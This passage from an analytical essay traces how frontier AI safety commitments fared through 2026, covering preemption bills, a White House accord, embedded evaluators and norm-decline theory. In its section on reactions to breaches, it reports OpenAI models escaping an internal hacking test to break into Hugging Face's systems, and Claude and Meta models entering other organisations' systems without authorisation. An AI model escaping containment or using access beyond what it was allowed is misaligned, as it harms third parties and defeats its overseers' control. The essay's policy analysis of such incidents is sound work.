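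Safety advocates reacted angrily. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft told the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. He thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is now. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI objected that evaluators could certify themselves, so they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim added that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models. With state laws gone, only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules.

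Hashim did think some of the draft's provisions were better than the FRONTIER Act's, including those on security, loss of containment and automated AI research. Calvin's comparison with existing law is also hard to settle. SB 53 gives California no power to block a model. The draft would create an explicit federal power to do so, but it would close off other routes that may never have been used successfully. Whether the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop depends on how well those routes would have worked.

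Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the company had always wanted preemption to be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and only in return for a very strong federal standard. He said Anthropic would revise the wording to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. Cimino defended a meaningful role for the courts as protection against abuse, but agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also said it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds. He promised further discussion of the courts' role and the thresholds, but no particular change to either.

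Mowshowitz objects that some AI accidents could be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. That would give a lot of power to an administration whose allies had been attacking Anthropic, so the company had an obvious reason to want a judge involved first. But fair treatment does not require such a high threshold. Congress could allow a short emergency order and require a prompt hearing, which would limit both dangers.

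In November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a more ambitious law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The law would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators working inside companies, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself and the pace of frontier development.

### What each proposal would put in place of state law

| Proposal | State frontier laws | Replacement | Classification |
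|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | No enforcement for ten years | None | Contests the validity of a legal duty |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and pressure over funding | A request for a federal law of unspecified strength | The same in effect, until Congress acts |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Barred for three years | Duties to address and disclose catastrophic risk | Applicatory |
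| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Narrower preemption | Frameworks, audits and incident reports | Applicatory |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Overrides the main duties and bars states from suspending models | Evaluations, incident reports and a power to block models through a court | Applicatory, but close to the line on holding models back |

Anthropic's draft is a borderline case under the third step of the coding rule, which is to check whether the duty could ever apply in practice. A court could in principle block a model under the draft, so Anthropic was not denying that governments should sometimes do so. But if judges read "imminent" strictly, they might never use the power before a disaster. Cimino conceded in a remark about the bar that this would be a failure.

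The classification also leaves out who would enforce the replacement. A federal duty worded the same as California's would have less effect if the officials enforcing it believed that catastrophic risk was a hoax, as the president has said. Disputes over who applies a norm are milder than disputes over its validity, but they can still determine whether anyone complies.

### The position in December 2026

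Congress has passed neither a moratorium nor a federal safety standard. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Lawfare, 2026), the elections could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it, because unfinished bills expire with the old Congress. The new majority is unlikely to accept preemption with nothing in return, but Trump can veto a strong standard, and overriding him would take two thirds of both chambers.

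A stalemate would favour the states. SB 53 remains in force, New York and Illinois will start applying their laws on 1 January 2027, and large developers will face their first compulsory audits a year later unless Congress or a court intervenes.

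## Reactions to breaches and the new commitments of 2026

A state can sue a developer for breaking its published framework, but most norms depend on less formal reactions, such as objections from rivals, employees, customers and governments. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann treat these reactions to violations as one of four indicators of a norm's robustness. Frontier AI developers' best-known retreats had been changes to the wording of their commitments, so there was little evidence of such reactions until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems.

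### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It did not know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack. The models had escaped from an internal test of their hacking abilities.

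Hugging Face, the victim, reacted mildly at first. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. But ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that his demands soon included details of the hack for others to study and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes similar demands from others in the industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions on 23 July. Within two days, the company had promised to publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee.

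*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed more in August about how the model had escaped. The pressure may have contributed to this disclosure, but OpenAI might have published as much without it. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the company pledged to support a joint investigation when it first admitted responsibility.

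OpenAI did not clearly break a promise. The Seoul commitments include testing for dangerous abilities, which OpenAI was doing when the models escaped. Most people would object to a break-in whatever they thought of safety frameworks, so the early complaints are weak evidence of support for the norm.

A New York Times investigation made OpenAI's conduct look worse. Two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), The Straits Times' republication of the investigation. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time, and the employees said nobody added any security measures. In November, *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational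 Security Lapses For Years* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, traced such concerns back to before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

If these accounts are right, managers put a release date ahead of a safety concern, which is the kind of decision that pause commitments are meant to prevent. They may still have complied with the wording of OpenAI's framework, because the company had not yet classed any model as Critical.

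In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of AI companies, called for OpenAI to replace its management and argued that the board should be liable if it did nothing. The White House was friendlier. Basu reports that on the day the investigation appeared, Brockman was there to sign a safety accord with President Trump, who praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

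### Pressure on Anthropic

In mid-November, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared in a published statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, spoke at the protest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Some of them argued that it had pushed the whole industry closer to self-improvement.

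Losing researchers probably hurts an AI company more than a protest does, because few people can do the work. Amodei describes using the same pressure in Anthropic's favour. When a recruit has chosen the company for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the employers they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is close to what Finnemore and Sikkink call socialisation, except that job candidates give out the praise and blame. By the same logic, researchers who leave Anthropic and explain why probably put pressure on it too.

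The protesters were asking for more than Anthropic had ever promised, since its policy treats automated AI research as a danger but does not ban it. Anthropic had also promised more than most companies. Zhu found that xAI had not published an account of any of its four revisions, yet the November protest took place outside Anthropic's office. There are sensible reasons to protest there, since Anthropic's critics include disappointed former supporters and the company may be more likely to listen. But if the public holds a company to whatever it has promised, other companies have a reason to promise less.

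On 12 November, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices. They want to block further development of the most advanced models, citing company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

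No developer has promised to stop altogether, so the suit would mostly impose a new prohibition rather than enforce an old commitment. Even if it fails, it could affect what executives say, because a chief executive whose warnings appear in a lawsuit has a reason to give fewer of them. Companies that sell shares to the public still have to tell investors about serious risks. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

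### A voluntary review and a forced withdrawal

The federal government had begun to change its approach before the Hugging Face incident. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of powerful models to test them and share the results with the government before release. On 2 June 2026, he signed an order that brought back a narrower, voluntary version of it.

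The main reason was Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws that spring. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order*, reports that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called an urgent meeting with Wall Street chief executives about it. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, describes how the new review should work:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and its director decides which models are capable enough to need review.
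2. A developer that has volunteered gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but refused after speaking to David Sacks, according to a Politico report cited in LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, favoured the voluntary first look that Trump eventually approved.

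The order supports one part of the norm, testing before release, but only for hacking capabilities. It gives the government no power to hold a model back and explicitly rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence. Unlike companies' own thresholds, the order's threshold would be the same for every developer, but outsiders could not check it because the tests are classified.

Craig McDonogh, a consultant quoted by PPC Land, points out that careful companies will take part in a voluntary review while others can decline without consequences. He nevertheless expects voluntary practices to become standard and then mandatory, especially if an unreviewed model later causes harm. The law firm Taft similarly suggested in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) that participation "may become an industry norm."

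Participation began to look less voluntary ten days after the order. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

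The government made a developer hold back its models for 19 days. This is hard to count as enforcement of the norm, because other companies learn little from a sanction unless they can see what standard the offender failed to meet. In early November, officials were still refusing to release details of their testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

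In a separate dispute in February, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge blocked the label and ruled that it was retaliation. When Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute worried that giving the NSA's director so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the review against companies such as Anthropic. The export-control action used different powers, but it raises the same suspicion, because either fear of dangerous models or hostility towards Anthropic could explain it.

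### The White House accord

By September, developers other than OpenAI had also lost control of models during testing. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta had also disclosed an incident. Amodei had also published his call for a slower pace. The administration responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a document of about a page that uses the name Trump now prefers for AI.

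Trump signed it on 29 September with OpenAI's president, Brockman, and the heads of five other companies: Amodei for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Huang for Nvidia, Zuckerberg for Meta and Sundar Pichai for Google. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company agreed to set up four layers of control and audit:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep the model from hacking into other systems.
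2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the process, receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

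Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it contains no penalties, but it could still have value. The Seoul commitments had no penalties either, and "morally binding" fairly describes any norm, since people who break one face disapproval rather than a fine. California law would also require a company to follow the four layers if it wrote them into its published framework.

A more serious weakness is that outsiders may never learn of a breach. The auditors and internal teams report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish what they find. No layer sets a capability threshold or specifies when a company must hold back a model. The layers clearly repeat only one of the five Seoul prescriptions, the duty to test. They also require an outside audit, which Seoul did not.

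The accord did little to spread the norm, because all six companies had already published frameworks. Deutscher points out that they had also adopted several of the accord's practices. Its main novelty was political. Vance, who told the Paris summit in 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety, praised an agreement on the subject. Trump signed a document that treats biological and chemical threats as real within weeks of calling fears about AI a hoax. The accord matters even if neither man believes in it, because critics can now cite it when challenging them.

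But *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the accord as an alternative to law and welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The signatories and their allies also disagree about how much the accord settled. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said that, thanks to Trump, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

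### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic had already promised a stronger form of outside scrutiny. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that companies host embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for its rivals. He also called for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

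Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) reports that six METR staff members have employee-like access, an arrangement the company compares to regulators stationing examiners inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. This is an important new right for METR, since Anthropic could have vetoed its review of Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the year. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

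OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The scope may matter as much as the right to publish, since an evaluator cannot report on work outside it that it does not see. METR now has access to both companies, which could help it compare them, but much of the industry's outside scrutiny now depends on one nonprofit.

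### A delay and a waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay on pacing. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise. His argument is against halting the whole field and does not rule out holding back a particular model.

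Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and no security incident had prompted the decision. It may extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress in January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

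Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Nolan presents the proposal as partly an answer to critics of self-improvement. If so, it is one of the clearer cases of criticism having an effect.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence against Karnofsky's worry that a pause would help rivals raise money, particularly since this delay is far shorter than the one he feared. Still, the rise gives other companies little reason to expect investors to punish a short delay.

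### Old promises and new ones

The new commitments differ from the older ones in when a company decides what to do, how precisely its duties are defined, whether outsiders can check that it meets them, and the consequences if it doesn't.

| Commitment | When the company decides | How specific it is | Can outsiders check it? | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause promise in Anthropic's first RSP, 2023 | In advance | Fairly specific about the danger level and the security required | Partly, but Anthropic judged its own tests | Damage to its reputation |
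| Seoul commitments, 2024 | In advance, but each company sets its own thresholds | General | Partly, through published frameworks | Reputation, and since 2026 possible penalties under California law for breaking a framework |
| White House accord, 2026 | In advance | Specific about who checks, general about what is safe enough | Hardly, unless companies publish the audits | Reputation |
| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | In advance | Specific about access and publication | Yes, within the agreed scope | A public dispute with the evaluators |
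| Anthropic's six-week delay, 2026 | At the time | Specific about its minimum length, general about what would end it | Partly | None, because Anthropic did not promise it beforehand |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, 2026 | In advance, as a trial | Specific about length, vague about which models count | Mainly by embedded evaluators | Reputation |

Deciding in advance matters because a company finds it easiest to promise restraint before it knows what it will have to give up. Anthropic took advantage of this in its first RSP, then abandoned its general commitment to pause as the sacrifice came closer. A delay chosen at the time is more certain to happen, since the company has already considered what it will lose. But it is little evidence that the company would delay the next model, which might be more dangerous and arrive when a rival is closer.

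The new steps allow better outside checks. Properly testing Anthropic's old pause promise would have required access to the company's internal evidence, which METR's staff now have. That access also makes some of the vaguer commitments more useful. For example, an evaluator working inside the company might be able to see whether Anthropic waits 14 days before using a model in its research, which outsiders cannot see.

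A company that breaks any of these promises still loses little compared with the revenue at stake. Anthropic dropped the central promise of its first RSP in February and sold shares to the public in November, which shows that reputation may count for little. Evaluators who could publish an account of what a company had done would be harder to ignore, but only if customers, employees or governments acted on what they read.

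### Renewed acceptance or softer promises

On the more hopeful reading, the events of 2026 made people take the norm more seriously. Employees and rivals complained, and developers gave access to outsiders who can publish what they find. Anthropic delayed a model although no accident had forced it to, and even an administration hostile to regulation felt it had to endorse testing and audits. The commercial benefits are consistent with this reading, since a norm is more likely to last if investors reward companies for keeping it.

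The less hopeful reading is that developers have replaced a demanding promise with several easier ones. The old promise specified when a company had to stop, whereas the accord does not. Anthropic's delay is voluntary, and the company can choose differently next time. The accord may also help politicians argue that the industry has the problem under control, as Sacks did on the day of the signing.

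The evidence supports the hopeful reading for testing and outside scrutiny, but the other reading for the pause commitment. A company could combine outside scrutiny with a pause commitment, for example by promising not to begin a training run until METR agreed that its security was adequate. Anthropic's current delay comes close because it depends on progress in security and alignment, but Anthropic alone decides in January whether that progress is enough.

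Even without such a promise, the new evaluators might bring warnings to the public earlier. The public heard about the reported warnings at OpenAI only after the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's tests and the right to publish could have raised the same concern publicly before the attack, though a redaction or a delay might still have hidden the important part.

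## How norms decline, and what each account predicts

Scholars disagree about how to describe a change in a developer's commitments, such as dropping a promise to pause but letting in outside evaluators. *International Norm Disputes* links a norm's decline to attacks on its core claims. Other researchers argue about what decline consists of, and some doubt that norms decline at all. These accounts predict different behaviour from developers, so what developers have done can help to choose between them.

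### The life cycle run backwards

Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle ends when people take a norm for granted. *Norm regress* (McKeown 2007), a thesis that became a journal article in 2009, describes how such a norm can decline. McKeown studies the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when senior members of the Bush administration presented torture as a necessary tool in the war on terror and wrote policy to match. McKeown calls them "norm revisionists". Many Americans came to accept torture as useful, which McKeown considers a crisis of legitimacy inside the country that had been the most important supporter of the ban on torture. Further torture by liberal states could then spread the crisis abroad.

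This is norm entrepreneurship in reverse. In Duck of Minerva's *death to norms* (2012), the political scientist Charli Carpenter quotes McKeown's comparison of the Bush administration's tactics with those of the campaign against land mines. The tactics were similar, but the administration used them to turn a humanitarian issue into a security one.

Carpenter concludes that, if McKeown is right, a government that openly claims a right to break a norm damages it more than one that breaks it and denies doing so, and that activists who press for a clear statement of policy may make things worse. By that logic, Anthropic did more harm by explaining why it would no longer promise to pause alone than it would have by quietly failing to pause. Williams and Freund argued roughly the opposite, that it was better to admit the problem.

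The torture case itself did not convince Carpenter. McKeown relied heavily on the American public's apathy, but the ban on torture is a norm among states, so other governments' reactions are better evidence. A country that tortures may also lose its own moral authority without weakening the authority of the norm.

Schmidt and Sikkink examined those reactions in *Breaking the Ban?* (2019). No state withdrew from the Convention against Torture, and more than forty joined between 2000 and 2017. After 2000, twenty-six countries formally objected when others tried to limit their own obligations under the treaty, which few had done before. But ten of the new members refused to recognise the authority of the committee that monitors the treaty, compared with five of the 120 or more that had joined by 2000.

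The damage seems to have been worst among governments that helped the United States. Forty foreign governments and Hong Kong had cooperated with the CIA's detention programme, and those that collaborated actively appear to have abused human rights more afterwards, especially where domestic law was weak. Many states with strong enforcement, however, defended the ban. If AI developers behave similarly, the companies most likely to follow a leader in retreating from a safety commitment are those not bound to it by law or contract.

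### Can an immature norm regress?

McKeown's model describes how internalised norms decay, but hardly anyone takes a pause commitment for granted as they do women's suffrage. One could therefore argue that the commitment was never internalised enough to decay in the way the model describes.

A norm can also stall before it is institutionalised, rather than go backwards. The moratorium on commercial whaling that took effect in 1986 seemed to establish that the practice was no longer acceptable, but *Arrested Development* (Bailey 2008) argues that the norm never became institutionalised. It was ambiguous, it conflicted with other powerful norms, and no community of experts formed to support it. Pause commitments are also ambiguous, and they conflict with beliefs about free competition and national security, but they do have expert supporters, including evaluators such as METR.

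*Norm internalisation revisited* (García Iommi, 2019) avoids part of the problem by redefining internalisation. A norm counts as internalised once it has formal validity, social recognition and cultural acceptance among those it concerns, even if they still argue about it and do not comply almost automatically. Regression then becomes a fourth stage of the cycle. This definition is easier to meet, but it would still require developers and the people affected to have shared a belief that a company must hold back a dangerous model.

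One could also drop the requirement and say that a norm can slip back from any stage, including the cascade. The evidence needed is much the same either way. A norm has lost ground if people once made sacrifices for it and then stopped, but it probably stalled if they only ever promised to make them. Telling these cases apart requires looking at what developers gave up before the retreat as well as at the retreat itself.

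### When norms disappear

In *Why Some Norms Disappear?*, Panke and Petersohn (2012) ask when a norm vanishes quickly or slowly, and when another norm takes its place. Their cases include the bans on mercenaries and on unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sink merchant ships without warning. A reader of Carpenter's post preferred their explanation to McKeown's partly because it does not require a competing norm to replace the old one.

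In *Norm challenges and norm death*, Panke and Petersohn (2016) used six cases to work out when a challenge abolishes a norm and when it only limits one. Where states already negotiate about the norm in an international organisation, challengers usually try to change it there. Otherwise, they stop complying. Either way, they need to be stronger than the norm's defenders to succeed.

What happens next depends on how precise the norm is and whether circumstances are changing. People can't reinterpret a precise norm to fit changing circumstances, so it disappears. When the norm is vague and circumstances are stable, people keep it but apply it to fewer cases.

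Suppose a company makes a precise promise, such as to test a model after every fourfold increase in computing power. If that interval becomes inconvenient, the company can keep the promise, break it or delete it. Had it promised to test "regularly", it could test half as often without breaking or rewriting the promise. Finnemore and Sikkink reported that precise norms tend to be more effective, but precision may also lead companies to break or delete them sooner.

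Frontier AI fits this theory awkwardly. The technology is changing fast, but much of the Seoul text is vague, a combination that falls between the two outcomes. Developers can also rewrite their own rules, so they don't have to renegotiate them with anyone or break them. The explanation also risks being circular if the only evidence that the challengers were stronger is that they won.

The ban on mercenaries is also a questionable example of a norm disappearing. *The anti-mercenary norm and the market for combat force* (Petersohn, 2021) describes a trade in combat services that has grown since 2013, even though the norm against it still exists and nobody has revised it. Petersohn's explanation is that some actors do best by complying with the norm and others by violating it. If a norm can exist alongside an active market in what it forbids, frequent violations are poor evidence that it has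 disappeared.

### Norms that change instead of dying

Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, make that point in general terms. They re-examine four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying: those against mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture, and the rule that states must formally declare war. In their view, none has died, but each has become obsolete (people no longer need it), been replaced by another norm, or been modified (people add exceptions or extend it to new cases).

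Percy and Sandholtz think scholars are too quick to conclude that a norm has died because they study one norm at a time and treat compliance as the main sign of its strength. Norms usually belong to larger structures that help them recover. A norm that seems to be declining may return later in a different form, so they recommend judging it over a long period. In 2009, for example, two years after McKeown's thesis described the "slow death" of the norm against torture, President Obama banned cruel treatment of detainees as one of his first acts in office.

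Disputes drive much of norm change. According to Sandholtz's *Dynamics of International Norm Change* (2008), a study of the rules against wartime plunder, general rules fit particular cases badly and different sets of rules conflict. Specific disputes expose these tensions and start arguments about them. A pause commitment could change this way if developers found that it conflicted with, say, a duty to help governments defend against hackers.

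The main objection is that the claim is hard to disprove. Percy and Sandholtz say a norm dies only if it "cease[s] to exist in any form", and very few ever do. If a company replaces its promise to hold back dangerous models with a promise to publish reports about them, some norm has survived by that definition. A fairer test is whether the new duty protects people as well as the old one did. Long-term change is also hard to judge here, because the oldest safety framework dates only from September 2023.

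Some of the disagreement is about terminology. García Iommi counts obsolescence, change and replacement as forms of regression, whereas Percy and Sandholtz treat them as alternatives to norm death. Niemann and Schillinger (2016) raise a deeper problem in *Contestation ‘all the way down’?*, arguing that even Wiener's approach, which assumes that people always dispute what norms mean, ends up treating dispute as a disturbance of some normal state. If a norm never had a settled meaning, nobody can say it has declined from one. The Seoul text is still a useful fixed point for comparison, but a departure from it is not automatically a decline.

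### Keeping the form

In all these accounts, the change in the norm eventually becomes visible. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains how an organisation can keep a norm on paper while its staff do something else. Society expects a respectable organisation to have certain formal structures, such as safety rules and a safety department, and having them brings legitimacy and resources. But following them strictly can get in the way of the work, so the organisation separates its formal structures from what its staff do, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

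Their examples are mostly schools and hospitals. An organisation can make its goals vaguer, avoid collecting data on results and turn inspections into ceremonies. Hospitals, they write, "treat, not cure, patients". Insiders and outsiders then assume in good faith that everything works as described. Inspection threatens this assumption, so Meyer and Rowan expect such organisations to keep inspection to a minimum.

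An AI developer in this position would publish an impressive framework because governments and customers expected one, but still release models on its existing schedule. Zhu used decoupling to explain why developers are less clear about loosening commitments than about strengthening them. However, Zhu compared frameworks with companies' descriptions of their revisions, and did not study the kind of gap Meyer and Rowan described, between a framework and what staff do.

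Decoupling does not easily explain why developers weaken the frameworks themselves, because a company that can ignore a promise has little reason to delete it. The risk of penalties under California's law may give companies a reason to do so, but developers were loosening commitments well before that law took effect.

Decoupling also does not necessarily mean that practice is worse than the documents suggest. Meyer and Rowan observe that people who commit to an organisation's public display often also work hard behind the scenes to make things succeed. They also regard decoupling as stable, so it would not be a decline if developers had adopted their frameworks from the start with practice decoupled from them.

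### Perhaps there was never a norm

A sceptic could say that a dozen companies wrote similar policies because they were in similar situations. Governments were asking for commitments, customers wanted reassurance, and the promises required little of the companies while no model was near a threshold. Suppose several airlines stop charging for luggage because passengers prefer it, and one later brings back the fee. Its rivals may copy it or advertise against it, but they do not accuse it of wrongdoing.

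Sociologists make a similar distinction. *Behavioral Regularities and Norm Stickiness*, by Horne, Tinkler and Przepiorka, defines norms as rules that people agree on to some degree and enforce socially. Where a norm exists, people expect others to react badly to a violation. Twelve similar documents would therefore amount to a norm only if developers also expected a bad reaction for ignoring them.

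However, companies made their promises together, in public, at Seoul. Anthropic's critics also accused it of going back on its word, a complaint people don't usually make about luggage fees.

But the sceptic can reasonably reply that these critics may have been enforcing the much older norm that people should keep their promises, whatever the subject. Showing that there is a norm about AI safety would require finding people who condemn a developer that had never promised anything, on the grounds that any company building such models ought to test them or hold them back.

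### What each account predicts

These scholars wrote mainly about states, schools and hospitals, so the table applies their arguments to AI developers by analogy. The predictions may differ across the Seoul prescriptions.

| What to look for | Regress | Disappearance | Change or replacement | Decoupling | No norm existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves first? | A leading supporter of the norm, in public | Developers strong enough to ignore its defenders | Whoever meets a case the old wording handles badly | Staff inside each company, out of public view | Whichever company finds its policy too costly |
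| Do others follow? | Yes, using the leader's reasons | Yes, as defenders lose influence | They settle on a revised or different duty | Similar gaps open up separately | Only if they face the same costs |
| Do developers feel they must justify departures? | At first, by pleading necessity, then less and less | Less and less | Yes, by appealing to the norm's purpose | They do not admit to any departure | Only as they would explain any business decision |
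| Do breaches draw sanctions? | Fewer over time | Too few or too weak to matter | Yes, including for breaches of the new duty | Rarely, because few people can see them | Only for harm, lawbreaking or broken promises |
| Do the formal documents survive? | Yes for a while, with more exceptions | Precise promises go, vague ones shrink | Yes, in a new form or in other documents | Yes, and they may grow | Only while they suit each company |
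| Does law take over? | Only if legislators still accept the norm | Unlikely while its challengers are stronger | Often, as one form of replacement | It may, but mostly by requiring more documents | It may, but it creates the duty rather than inheriting it |

The accounts differ most clearly over whether words or conduct change first. In McKeown's account, influential people first argue for an exception, which makes others more willing to accept violations. Panke and Petersohn expect challengers to start by breaking the norm when there is no forum for negotiating it, as is largely true of frontier AI. Under decoupling, conduct departs from the norm, and what people say about the norm may never change to match.

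Access for inspectors is a good test of decoupling, because a company whose practice differs greatly from its documents has the most to lose from inspection. Signing an agreement with an evaluator would not rule out decoupling, since Meyer and Rowan expect inspections to become ceremonial. It would be stronger evidence against decoupling if the evaluator published embarrassing findings and the company changed its practice in response.

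Replacement and regress can both begin when a leading company withdraws a promise and gives its reasons, but they differ in what follows. If the norm is being replaced, some other duty should lead developers to hold back at least some of the models they would have held back under the old promise. If it is regressing, rivals should cite the leader's example when they drop their own promises, and critics should gradually stop objecting.

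Another test is whether developers treat precise and vague promises differently. Panke and Petersohn's argument implies that developers will delete fixed intervals and numerical thresholds but keep general promises and apply them more narrowly. If developers removed precise and vague promises at the same rate, wording would not explain much. Anyone using Zhu's coding to check this would first have to classify each promise as precise or vague.

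The best test of the sceptical account would be a breach that harmed nobody, broke no law and contradicted none of the company's own promises. If other developers, employees or customers still objected, they would be enforcing a shared standard. Rivals' objections should be treated with some caution, because rivals benefit from making a competitor look reckless. Objections from employees who resign over the breach are better evidence, because those employees give something up.

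Whether new laws pass does less to distinguish the accounts, because most of them allow for new legislation, but what the laws require is more informative. A law that let a regulator stop a dangerous release would replace part of what a pause commitment was supposed to do. A law that only required companies to publish their frameworks would be equally compatible with decoupling, unless someone also had the power to check what the companies did.
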